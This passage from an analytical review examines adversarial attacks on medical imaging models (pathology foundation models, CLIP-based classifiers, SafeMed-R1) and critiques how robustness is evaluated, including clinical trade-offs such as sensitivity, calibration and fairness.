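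Even then, the ranking would hold only for the kind of attack tested. *AMGAA*, which presents a new attack on transformers, calls their general advantage over convolutional networks controversial. One reason is Patch-Fool, which disrupts the attention between patches by altering a few important ones instead of spreading a faint change over the whole image. It may fool transformers more easily than convolutional networks. A transformer that is the most robust backbone under a faint ℓ∞ attack could therefore be the least robust when the attacker can change a small part of the scan by any amount.

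## Are large pretrained medical models more robust?

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data, such as millions of tissue images, so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The evidence so far doesn't show that pathology foundation models resist attacks better than older networks, although they cope better with changes in stain and image quality. In one experiment, adding the same faint pattern to every image reduced a leading pathology model's accuracy to roughly that of guessing.

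### What can an attacker reach?

Using a foundation model for diagnosis takes the least computation when its weights are left frozen. The hospital keeps the encoder, another name for the backbone, as its developers released it and trains only a small classifier on the encoder's features. Many encoders are free to download, so an attacker can have an exact copy of almost the whole system. The attacker doesn't need the classifier, because any classifier will fail if the features it receives are distorted enough.

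Shams and colleagues attacked a transformer trained for retinal photographs. After the attack, an image's features were more similar on average to those of an image with a different diagnosis (cosine similarity 0.84) than to its own original features (0.34). Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

With full fine-tuning, the hospital continues training all the weights on its own images. An outsider who downloads the original encoder then has only a substitute for the hospital's version, and is limited to transfer attacks and queries. This may make attacks harder, but transfer attacks often work.

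A hospital can also skip the classifier and match images to text. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, has an image encoder f and a text encoder g. The user writes a caption t_c for each diagnosis c, and the probability of that diagnosis for an image x is

p_c = exp(s · cos(f(x), g(t_c))) / Σ_k exp(s · cos(f(x), g(t_k)))

where s is a constant, about 100 in the original CLIP. This is "zero-shot" classification, because it needs no labelled images for the new task. If the similarities to two captions are 0.30 and 0.28, the first diagnosis gets a probability of 88%. An attacker who changes the gap between them by just over 0.02 changes the diagnosis. Anyone with the public model who can guess the captions has everything needed for a white-box attack.

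### One pattern against seven pathology models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked frozen encoders. They looked for one perturbation δ that minimises the average over many images of

cos(f(x), f(x + δ))

with no pixel changing by more than 20 grey levels. This makes the features of the attacked images as unlike the originals as possible, and it uses neither labels nor a classifier. They made the pattern from 900 patches of colorectal tissue in about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using all 100,000 available patches brought no significant improvement.

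They then added the pattern to patches from 50 other patients and had a linear classifier sort the patches into nine tissue types. Accuracy with UNI2-h, the encoder used to make the pattern, fell from 97.37% to 12.27%. The pattern also lowered accuracy with encoders that weren't used to make it, from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. On tumours from six other sites, accuracy fell by about 20% across the seven models. Random noise of up to 20 grey levels barely changed accuracy, so the damage comes from the pattern's structure.

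Narrower patterns, made with the classifier and the true labels, did more damage to the images used to make them but carried over less well:

| Pattern made for | Accuracy on the images used to make it (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 0.00 | 95.00 |
| One tissue type | 1.42 | 29.80 |
| All tissue types | 14.10 | 12.27 |

For the pattern made for one tissue type, both figures refer to that type only.

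This is good evidence that undefended pathology models share a weakness, and that keeping a model secret doesn't fully protect it. It doesn't show that these models are weaker than a ResNet, because Wang and colleagues tested only vision transformers. They also allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to 20 grey levels, compared with the usual eight.

An attack on a real laboratory would also be harder. The researchers added the pattern to patches that were already the size the encoder accepts, and the pattern often has a grid that lines up with the small squares into which a transformer divides its input. An attacker who alters a whole slide might not know where the software will cut it into patches. Shifting the pattern by a few pixels and measuring accuracy again would show how much the alignment matters.

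Wang and colleagues suggest "vaccinating" models by training them on such patterns, but they didn't test this. Training on one fixed pattern would probably protect only against similar ones, and an attacker can make another in 13 minutes.

### A large benchmark with a weak attack

In *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?*, Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that match tissue to captions, including the original CLIP. Their benchmark, Histo-VL, has more than 5 million patches from 26 organs. They attacked the images only with FGSM. Accuracy barely changed at ε = 0.01, but fell by up to 14% at ε = 0.1 and by up to 20% at ε = 0.3.

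If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget is about 77 grey levels. If an undefended model loses only 20% at that budget, the attack was almost certainly poor, because a single FGSM step of that size easily overshoots. The scores could be far above the true robust accuracy, so they can't support the finding that PLIP, QuiltNet and BiomedCLIP, which were trained on online data, are more robust than CONCH. Running PGD at two, four and eight grey levels would be a much better test.

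Some of the models also had little accuracy to lose. On one two-class set of stomach images, their balanced accuracies before any attack ranged from 47% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. This may partly explain why accuracy fell more on tasks with many classes.

The wording of the captions mattered more than the attack. On one tissue dataset, CONCH had a balanced accuracy of 66.5% with captions like "a photomicrograph showing adipose tissue" and 39.8% with captions like "presence of adipose tissue". Misspellings could lower scores even more, and swapping two letters reduced PLIP's score on lung tissue from 81.0% to 15.4%. A hospital normally writes its own captions, so it can prevent this by keeping the wording fixed and protecting the file. It also has to test that wording on its own images.

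### Attack, stain or another hospital?

Al Majzoub and colleagues also compared patches with and without stain normalization, which adjusts the colours of slides to a common standard. Without it, balanced accuracy fell by 2% to 12%. These colour differences are a distribution shift, since nobody chose them to fool the network, but papers often call resistance to such shifts "robustness" too. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) warns that even "robust fine-tuning" usually means preparing a model for unfamiliar data rather than for attacks.

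Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, measured a mixture of the two. They compared twelve pathology foundation models with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on four tissue datasets, using frozen encoders and a linear classifier. Their eleven perturbations include noise, brightness, compression, stain, blur and rotation. For each one, software searched for the most harmful setting within a limit, and the researchers raised the limit in equal steps from its lowest value to its highest. Their Perturbation Performance Index is the average AUC over those L steps:

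PPI = (1/L) · Σ AUC(τ_l)

where τ_l runs from 0 to 1. The index was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, 0.6 to 0.75 for changes of stain and colour, and 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom. The best foundation models beat the ResNets, while some of the smaller ones also did poorly.

The index doesn't show at which strengths a model fails. A model with AUCs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 at five strengths has an index of 0.55. A model with a nearly useless AUC of 0.55 at every strength has the same index, though the first may be excellent on the mild changes a clinic is likely to see. The index also depends on the highest strength tested. Testing the first model at five higher strengths, with an AUC of 0.10 at each, would lower its index to 0.325.

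The tests for different kinds of perturbation aren't equally hard either. For pixel noise, the software follows the gradient and can adjust many pixels, so the test is close to an ordinary white-box attack. For rotation, it tries random angles. This difference may partly explain the low scores for noise and the high scores for rotation.

In a separate test, Yajnik and colleagues imitated a change of hospital by grouping similar images, holding out whole groups and training the classifier on the rest. Compared with random splits, the average AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the dataset. Leading foundation models such as Virchow2 and UNI2 lost about 0.07 on average, while the ResNets and some earlier foundation models lost up to 0.36. This supports choosing a foundation model for its resistance to distribution shift, although real images from a new hospital would be a better test.

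Larger models weren't consistently better. The gains from size levelled off at about 300 to 600 million parameters in the perturbation tests and about 600 million in the held-out tests. The paper suggests a slight decline beyond that point, but the confidence interval for that decline includes zero.

A model that handles stain and blur well can still be easy to attack. Virchow2 was among the best models in this benchmark, and the larger GigaPath was no better. Yet under the attack pattern made on UNI2-h, Virchow2 was only about half as accurate as GigaPath. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and Virchow2 may resemble UNI2-h more closely. Still, a hospital can't use a model's score for handling stain and blur in place of its score for resisting attacks, or the reverse.

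*MedFM-Robust* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests 40 types of image damage, 28 of them specific to medicine, but no adversarial attacks. In zero-shot question answering, the medical models' performance fell by less than 20%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, fell by 54%. These results are little evidence of how any of the models would perform under PGD.

### Is it safer to fine-tune the whole model?

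The fine-tuning method seems to affect how robust a model is to image damage. *MedFM-Robust* found that models for outlining organs and lesions degraded almost twice as much after LoRA as after full fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

For attacks, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, compared a frozen CLIP encoder with a fully fine-tuned one. They used federated learning, in which several hospitals train a common model without sharing images. FedAvg averages all the hospitals' weights, while FedBN lets each hospital keep its own normalization layers. These are some of the accuracies under PGD on small CT images of 11 organs:

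| Encoder | Federated method | ε = 0.01 (%) | ε = 0.03 (%) | ε = 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | FedAvg | 77.0 | 64.4 | 49.1 |
| Frozen | FedBN | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fully fine-tuned | FedAvg | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Fully fine-tuned | FedBN | 96.4 | 95.6 | 89.3 |

The undefended model's 89% accuracy at the largest of these budgets is much more likely to reflect a faulty attack than real robustness, since almost no defended network in the medical literature does as well. At ε = 0.03, PGD took ten steps of 0.001, so starting from the original image it could change each pixel by at most 0.01, a third of its budget. FGSM reduced the frozen FedAvg model's accuracy further at the same budget, to 56.3%, which also suggests that PGD was too weak. The fully fine-tuned FedAvg model probably failed because it never learned the task, as its published success rates imply a clean accuracy of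 only about 6%.

Fime and colleagues also tried two defences that do not change the model's weights. Test-Time Counterattack checks for features that stay unusually stable when the image changes at random, then alters the image to shift them. CLIPure moves the features towards values typical of clean images. The researchers conclude that both reduce the harm, but on the frozen FedAvg model at ε = 0.01, the counterattack lowered accuracy under PGD from 77.0% to 21.0%. On kidney-cell images, accuracy with the counterattack was 32.07% under all four attacks at all three strengths, as would happen if the model gave every image the same answer. CLIPure did better on the CT images, with 53.2% against 49.1% at ε = 0.05, but it lowered accuracy slightly at ε = 0.01. The researchers did not test either defence against an adaptive attack.

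### Defended CLIP models on chest X-rays

Adversarial training also works on a pretrained image encoder. TeCoA does this with the ordinary min–max objective, using the caption probabilities in the formula for p_c. PMG-FT adds a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. FARE doesn't use labels or captions. For each image, it minimises

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder and f the one in training. This pulls the features of attacked images towards the original features of clean ones, so captions and classifiers built for the old encoder should still work. On everyday images, *Robust CLIP* (2024) found FARE more robust on average than TeCoA at two grey levels and slightly more robust at four.

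Dong and colleagues applied all three to a CLIP model pretrained on radiology images. They fine-tuned it on MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, and tested it zero-shot on three other datasets. Each cell gives the clean AUC, then the AUC under PGD with 20 steps:

| Dataset | TeCoA | PMG-FT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.674 / 0.526 | 0.692 / 0.538 | 0.702 / 0.541 |
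| CheXpert | 0.857 / 0.685 | 0.850 / 0.688 | 0.866 / 0.694 |
| PadChest | 0.602 / 0.483 | 0.619 / 0.495 | 0.627 / 0.505 |

The survey's conclusion that robustness carries over well to new datasets is true at most for CheXpert. On PadChest, which has 192 labels including rare diseases, all three models perform at chance under attack, and on ChestX-ray14 they perform barely above chance. The scores are also upper limits, because PGD was the only attack used.

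FARE came first on every dataset, with and without the attack, but never by more than 0.03. The comparison has no undefended CLIP model, so we don't know how much defending CLIP lowers performance on clean images. The results are also reported without ε, so we can't compare them with those of the ResNet-18 that the same researchers trained on ChestX-ray14.

These defences can also do poorly when an attack targets a broad category, such as "car", instead of a specific one, such as "taxi". Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this for TeCoA, PMG-FT and FARE on everyday photographs in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*. The medical equivalent might be an attack that changes "malignant" to "benign", regardless of which disease the model names. Evaluators should test this too, because treatment often depends on the broad category.

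### SafeMed-R1

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive figures for a defended medical foundation model. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, on 88,995 image-question pairs covering eight types of imaging, from CT to microscopy. They used LoRA in two stages, first training the model to imitate good answers and then using reinforcement learning to train it to write reasoning that a second model scored highly. They added PGD attacks to both stages.

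| Model | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no fine-tuning | 78.00 | 59.50 |
| MedGemma-4B, no fine-tuning | 68.75 | 54.38 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answer | 95.43 | 26.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.25 | 25.14 |
| SafeMed-R1, direct answer | 92.77 | 82.27 |
| SafeMed-R1, with reasoning | 91.47 | 84.45 |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by less than 3 points and seems to raise accuracy under attack by almost 60. Training took modestly longer, at 192 hours per type of imaging instead of 144, on 16 data-centre graphics processors.

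The undefended models' scores suggest that the attack was weak. A competent white-box attack should bring Qwen3-VL-4B close to zero, but the model still scored 59.50% without fine-tuning. The models with ordinary fine-tuning scored about 25%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give, whereas a strong attack should push them well below that. So the true robust accuracy is at most 84.45% and could be much lower. The models without fine-tuning may also have been tested on fewer questions, since all their scores for the separate types of imaging are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 questions each.

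The paper does not give the perturbation budget, ε, for the test attack. In training, PGD took five steps within a budget of 0.01 and changed the model's input embeddings (the numbers into which the model first converts its input) rather than the pixels. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only PGD on the images and did not try the Carlini–Wagner attack or an adaptive attack on the reasoning. They also describe adding randomized smoothing to guarantee robustness, but they report no guaranteed radius for any image and say that this evaluation takes a lot of computation.

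They conclude that written reasoning makes the model more robust, because the defended version with reasoning beat the defended version that answers directly by 2.2 points under attack. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the version with reasoning did slightly worse. *When Background Matters* (2026) also attributes greater robustness to reasoning. Its attack transfers to models whose weights are secret. The attack's success score was 0.672 on InternVL, a general-purpose model, but 0.340 on MedVLM-R1 and 0.408 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering. However, these models differ in many other ways, and the attack may transfer better to models that resemble the ones used to make it.

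Reasoning could also make a model harder to test without making it safer. A model writes its reasoning one word at a time, and choosing a word gives no usable gradient. A standard PGD attack is therefore computed against fixed text, but the model may write different text once the image changes. An adaptive attacker could let the model write new reasoning every few steps and then maximise the probability of a wrong final answer given that reasoning. If SafeMed-R1 kept most of its 84.45% accuracy under that attack, at a stated budget that brings the undefended models close to zero, the evidence that it is robust would be much stronger.

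## Is a defended network still good enough for diagnosis?

In most of Dong and colleagues' comparisons, a defence lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. A hospital couldn't work out from that figure alone how many patients the defence would harm, because a missed cancer and a false alarm count equally as errors. Nor could it tell whether adjusting the network afterwards would make up for the loss.

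### Ten thousand people screened

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer. Its undefended network has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The table compares it with two defended networks, each of which loses five points on one of the two measures:

| Sensitivity / specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
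|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 95% | 54 | 6 | 497 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| 85% / 95% | 51 | 9 | 497 | 94.9 | 90.0 |
| 90% / 90% | 54 | 6 | 994 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The first defended network misses three more cancers and its accuracy hardly changes, while the second raises 497 more false alarms and loses five points of accuracy. Many patients would prefer the second network, even though the first is clearly more accurate.

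The two networks have the same balanced accuracy. With 60 cancers among 10,000 people, one missed cancer lowers this score as much as about 166 false alarms. That weighting may be closer to what a clinic wants, but it depends only on how rare the disease is. A clinic has to decide how many healthy people it is willing to recall to find one more cancer.

### Moving the threshold

A clinic can miss fewer cancers, but cause more false alarms, by lowering the threshold score above which the network recalls a patient. If the scores of healthy people and of cancer patients follow two normal distributions with the same spread, lowering the undefended network's threshold until specificity falls from 95% to 90% raises sensitivity from 90% to 95%. The network then finds 57 cancers instead of 54, with 497 more false alarms.

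The same adjustment can restore sensitivity lost to a defence. The defended network with 85% sensitivity returns to 90% if the clinic lowers its threshold until specificity is 91.9%. It then raises 803 false alarms, 306 more than the undefended network, but misses no more cancers. Comparing networks at equal sensitivity shows a clinic how many extra recalls to plan for.

The AUC reflects little of this loss. Under the same assumption, it is 0.981 for the undefended network and 0.971 for the defended one, a difference that many researchers would call negligible. The AUC is the average sensitivity across specificities from 0% to 100%, but a screening clinic uses only the top of that range. If a network lost five percentage points of sensitivity at every specificity above 90%, its AUC would fall by only 0.005, and a small gain at specificities that no clinic would use could offset that fall.

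The AUC can also stay the same while sensitivity falls. If a defence lowered every score by half a standard deviation, the ranking of patients would not change, so the AUC would not either. But at the old threshold, the network would find only 47 of the 60 cancers and raise 159 false alarms. The clinic could undo this completely by choosing a new threshold, if someone noticed the change.

This happens in practice when hospitals change scanners. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a mammography network's threshold on images from one make of scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. On three other makes, the AUC stayed about as high, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. On one of them, sensitivity and specificity added up to about 130%,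 compared with 165% after they realigned the scores. Realignment matches the distribution of the new scores to that of the old ones. It needs no diagnoses, and about 250 patients were enough.

A defence changes the network instead of the images, but it could shift the scores in much the same way. Researchers should therefore report a defended network's sensitivity and specificity twice, once at the undefended network's threshold and once at a new threshold chosen on separate validation images. The first pair shows what would happen if a hospital swapped the networks without changing the threshold. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) takes this approach, applying the original model's threshold to every retrained one. The second pair shows how much performance is still lost after the threshold is adjusted. Even a single hospital may need more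 than one threshold, since *RAISE* (2023) notes that screening for breast cancer and assessing suspected cases need different ones.

### Can a doctor trust the network's confidence?

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images on which it is 80% confident, it should classify 80% correctly. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute

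ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

where n_k is the number of predictions in bin k and N is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes 100 with 60% confidence and gets 58 right. Its ECE is half of 0.10 plus half of 0.02, or 0.06. The AUC can't detect such errors because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, and adversarial training often shifts them towards underconfidence. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examined 23 robust models on everyday images and found that they tended to be underconfident. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports a similar effect, but warns that the ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, as it is for several of the defended Messidor networks. The underconfidence probably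 arises because these networks are trained on attacked images that they often get wrong, and making less confident predictions on such images lowers the loss.

Underconfidence can cause both false positives and false negatives. In a two-class task, it pulls every probability towards 50%. A clinic that refers any mole with more than a 10% chance of melanoma would refer more harmless ones, because a mole that should score 5% might score 15%. A clinic that fast-tracks patients above 90% would fail to fast-track some melanomas. The hospital can usually correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on labelled images. With two classes, the scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUC.

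Recalibrating on clean images doesn't keep a network's confidence reliable under attack. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker can make a network arbitrarily over- or underconfident without changing its correct diagnosis. For each confidence bin, they calculate an upper limit on the calibration error under attack by adding the error on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and the most the attack could change the confidence. They tested this limit on undefended networks with 11 MedMNIST datasets. On the eight where the test images resembled the validation images, the limit held for at least 90% of bins.

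These limits are still too loose to be very useful. For a ResNet-18 on those eight datasets, they differed from the actual error by 0.44 to 0.59 on average, where the maximum possible error is 1. The attack budget was also tiny, with an ℓ2 size of 0.1, which is about a tenth of a grey level per pixel on a 224 × 224 greyscale image if pixels run from 0 to 1. The method also doesn't prove that the limits hold, because it uses the gradient at the original image to estimate how fast confidence can change, and confidence may change faster nearby.

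### Clinical measures in recent studies

Three studies from 2026 report more than accuracy, but none of them compares a diagnostic network's sensitivity and specificity before and after adversarial training.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) studies how quantization affects networks that detect malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. Quantization stores a network's weights as 8-bit integers so that it fits on a phone. It shrank a transformer called Swin-Tiny from 110 to 28 megabytes and left its accuracy at about 98%. It also seemed to protect against FGSM, under which the quantized network kept 68% accuracy and the original 15%. But accuracy fell to zero under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, so the apparent protection was gradient masking.

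Hasan and colleagues' "clinical safety" measures mostly test whether the network recognises that a white blood cell is not the kind of cell it was trained on, which is a separate question from diagnosis. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the malaria images, the network also accepted 52% of the white cells. Its expected calibration error was 0.48. Both figures were nearly the same before compression, so quantization did little harm, but they are poor for a network described as clinically safe. The paper also wrongly treats a p-value of 0.09 as proof that the original and compressed networks are equivalent.

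Classifying single cells accurately is also not enough for a diagnosis. Hasan and colleagues imagine a defence that lowers accuracy on malaria smears from 98% to 92%. If specificity per cell also fell from 98% to 92%, a smear with 1,000 healthy cells would produce about 80 false positives instead of 20. A light infection may involve only one or two cells in a thousand, so even the network with 98% specificity would need a further step to diagnose a patient.

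In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained a DenseNet121 on 600 chest X-rays and tested it on 150, divided equally between COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. An FGSM attack at ε = 0.021 lowered overall accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.2% to 69.8%). The share of normal lungs classified correctly fell from 78% to 42%, and the share of COVID-19 cases from 100% to 72%.

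The attack clearly did damage, but 50 images per diagnosis are too few for finer conclusions. A perfect score on 50 COVID-19 images is compatible with a true sensitivity of 93%. The published interval for clean accuracy has zero width, but it should run from about 83% to 93%. Measuring how much a defence reduces diagnostic accuracy takes far more images. Without a paired comparison, researchers would need about 680 diseased cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. At the cancer rate in the screening example, finding that many cases would require screening more than 110,000 people, so researchers have to collect diseased cases deliberately.

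Gabriel and Yusuf also tried simple defences. Under attack, blurring the images reduced accuracy to 34.7%, about what guessing would give, and a vote over five shifted or flipped copies raised it to 72.7%. They conclude that blurring destroys the signs of disease. This is plausible, but they don't report how either defence affects clean images, which would have tested it directly. They also describe a short round of adversarial training but give no result for it.

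They also suggest that clinical networks may already be failing in routine use, because scanners and compression change pixels by similar amounts. But size alone doesn't make a change harmful. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, a study of brain tumour MRI, FGSM at ε = 0.03 changed 56.7% of a network's answers, while random noise of the same size changed none.

The third study, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026), did measure task performance before and after adversarial training. Its network assesses image quality instead of diagnosing patients. It takes CT scans of a plastic test object and estimates, as a human observer would, whether a faint insert is visible and where it is. Hospitals could use such a network to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable images.

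Balli and colleagues trained a network with half of the loss from clean images and half from attacked ones. The success rate of a Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 52% to 7%. They measured performance with a version of the AUC that counts a detection only if the location is right, and found no statistically significant change. The network's performance also stayed close to that of the human observers. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the network is still useful, because the task includes locating what is detected.

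This result may not carry over to diagnosis, where the signs of disease vary much more than plastic cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. The robustness figure is also doubtful. A Carlini–Wagner attack with no fixed budget should defeat nearly every undefended network, so a 52% success rate suggests the attack worked badly from the start. This may be because the network gives a single score, which the researchers had to convert into four artificial classes before attacking it.

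### Do some patients lose more than others?

A small drop in overall accuracy can include a large drop for a small group of patients. If accuracy falls by 20 points for 5% of patients and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by one point.

On everyday photographs, adversarial training affects some classes far more than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that an ordinary network had an error rate of roughly 2% to 12% in every class of CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the error rate was 15.5% on average, 6.1% for cars and 32.8% for cats. Cats are easy to confuse with dogs, and the defence seems to increase errors in classes that are already difficult. A defended network could likewise misclassify more of the melanomas that resemble ordinary moles.

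The best medical evidence comes from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, who used DermaMNIST. Its commonest diagnosis, the ordinary mole, has 59 times as many images as its rarest. These are the balanced accuracies at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 18.9 | 10.5 |
| MART | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| AT-BSL | 48.6 | 21.0 |
| TAET | 48.4 | 21.7 |

With seven diagnoses, a network that always gave the same answer would score 14.3%, so the networks trained with TRADES and MART barely recognised most of the diseases. Such networks could still have a respectable plain accuracy, because about two-thirds of the images show ordinary moles.

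AT-BSL and TAET are forms of adversarial training that adjust for rare classes. AT-BSL adds the logarithm of each class's image count to its logit during training. A diagnosis with 59 times as many images as another therefore has about 4.1 more added to its logit, and the network has to learn to score the rarer diagnosis higher to compensate. AT-BSL stops adding these terms at test time, but the network still gives the rarer diagnosis the higher scores it learned. TAET trains on clean images for 40 epochs, then switches to attacked images and a loss that weights every class equally and penalises differences between classes.

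The comparison has no undefended network, so it doesn't show how much of the failure on rare diseases is due to the defence. Some of the failure probably comes from the imbalance itself, because *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) finds that accuracy on a rare class falls as the imbalance grows, with or without adversarial training. The table in *TAET* also gives TRADES a balanced accuracy of 31.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 18.9% on clean images, which is impossible. But the 30-point gap between the methods is large enough to suggest that anyone defending a network on unbalanced data should use a loss designed for rare classes.

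Such a loss can lower overall accuracy or robustness, as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found when it gave weak classes more weight on everyday photographs. In medicine, that may be a good trade-off if the weak class is melanoma.

Attacks also affect some diagnoses more than others, which a single robust accuracy figure would not show. In the brain tumour study, FGSM at ε = 0.03 changed 83.4% of the answers for meningioma, a usually benign tumour, and 33.9% of those for glioma.

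None of these studies compares results by patients' age, sex or skin colour. Dark skin is scarce in many dermatology datasets, so if adversarial training harms performance most on rare kinds of image, it could harm diagnosis more for people with dark skin than for others. Researchers could check this by reporting sensitivity and specificity for each group before and after the defence, at the same threshold.

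### Is the threat worth the cost?

No one knows how often attackers perturb medical images, if they do at all, but we can calculate how often they would have to for a defence to improve detection overall. In the screening example, suppose an attack makes the undefended network miss every cancer, while the defended network still finds 60% of the cancers in attacked images. If the defence lowers sensitivity on clean images from 90% to 85%, the defended network finds more cancers overall only if attackers tamper with more than about 8% of the cancer patients' images.

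Security outside the network can stop many of these attacks without lowering clean accuracy. Hasan and colleagues recommend cryptographic checks on the data, similar to the digital fingerprints that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed. If the scanner signs each fingerprint with a secret key, an attacker can't substitute a new one. Changing one pixel by one grey level changes the fingerprint, so the check catches even perturbations that no detector would find. Resizing or compressing the image also changes the fingerprint, so the check has to happen before these steps, or each program that alters the image has to sign the new version.

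A signature can't help if the attacker acts before the scanner signs the image, for example by putting a printed pattern on a blood smear. It is also little help against a dishonest clinic that can feed its own scanner whatever it likes. An insurer that receives images from thousands of clinics therefore has more reason to want a robust network than a hospital that diagnoses its own patients on its own machines.

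The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems must withstand "where appropriate". The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI devices, issued in January 2025, mentions altered inputs that deceive a model as a security risk. Neither specifies an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. According to Gabriel and Yusuf, no framework requires adversarial testing of clinical AI in Nigeria or most of sub-Saharan Africa. They want every developer to publish a map of how accuracy falls as ε grows, but the map would be useful only if the attack were strong. In their own results, accuracy rises from 62% to 64% when ε doubles, which suggests that their attack, FGSM, was too weak.

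The main argument for accepting some loss of clean accuracy is that attacks can do a different kind of harm from ordinary errors. Ordinary errors are scattered among patients, and doctors can learn which cases a network tends to get wrong. An attacker can choose the victims and the direction of the error, and can make every diagnosis wrong on the same day. A defended network may also do better on blurred or noisy images, which are far more common than attacked ones. If the lost accuracy means a few hundred extra recalls per 10,000 people, a clinic with enough staff might reasonably accept it.

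Hasan and colleagues make the opposing argument that a defended network's lower clean accuracy means missed diagnoses now, while the attacks it protects against are still theoretical. The protection is also partial, since even the defended Wide-ResNets misclassified more than half of the Messidor images under AutoAttack. A hospital could not safely rely on such a network during an attack, so it would need the outside safeguards anyway.

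For a hospital that controls its own scanners, the second argument is stronger at budgets of around eight grey levels. Signed images and an accurate undefended network would serve its patients better, especially if a radiologist also reads each scan, since a perturbation too faint to see doesn't affect the radiologist's reading. An insurer's errors in checking claims cost money more often than they cause deaths, and the people sending the images may profit from deceiving it, so it could run a defended network alongside an ordinary one and send any disagreement to a human reviewer. Before relying on that, it would need to measure how often the two disagree on unaltered images and test the pair against an attacker who tries to fool both at once.
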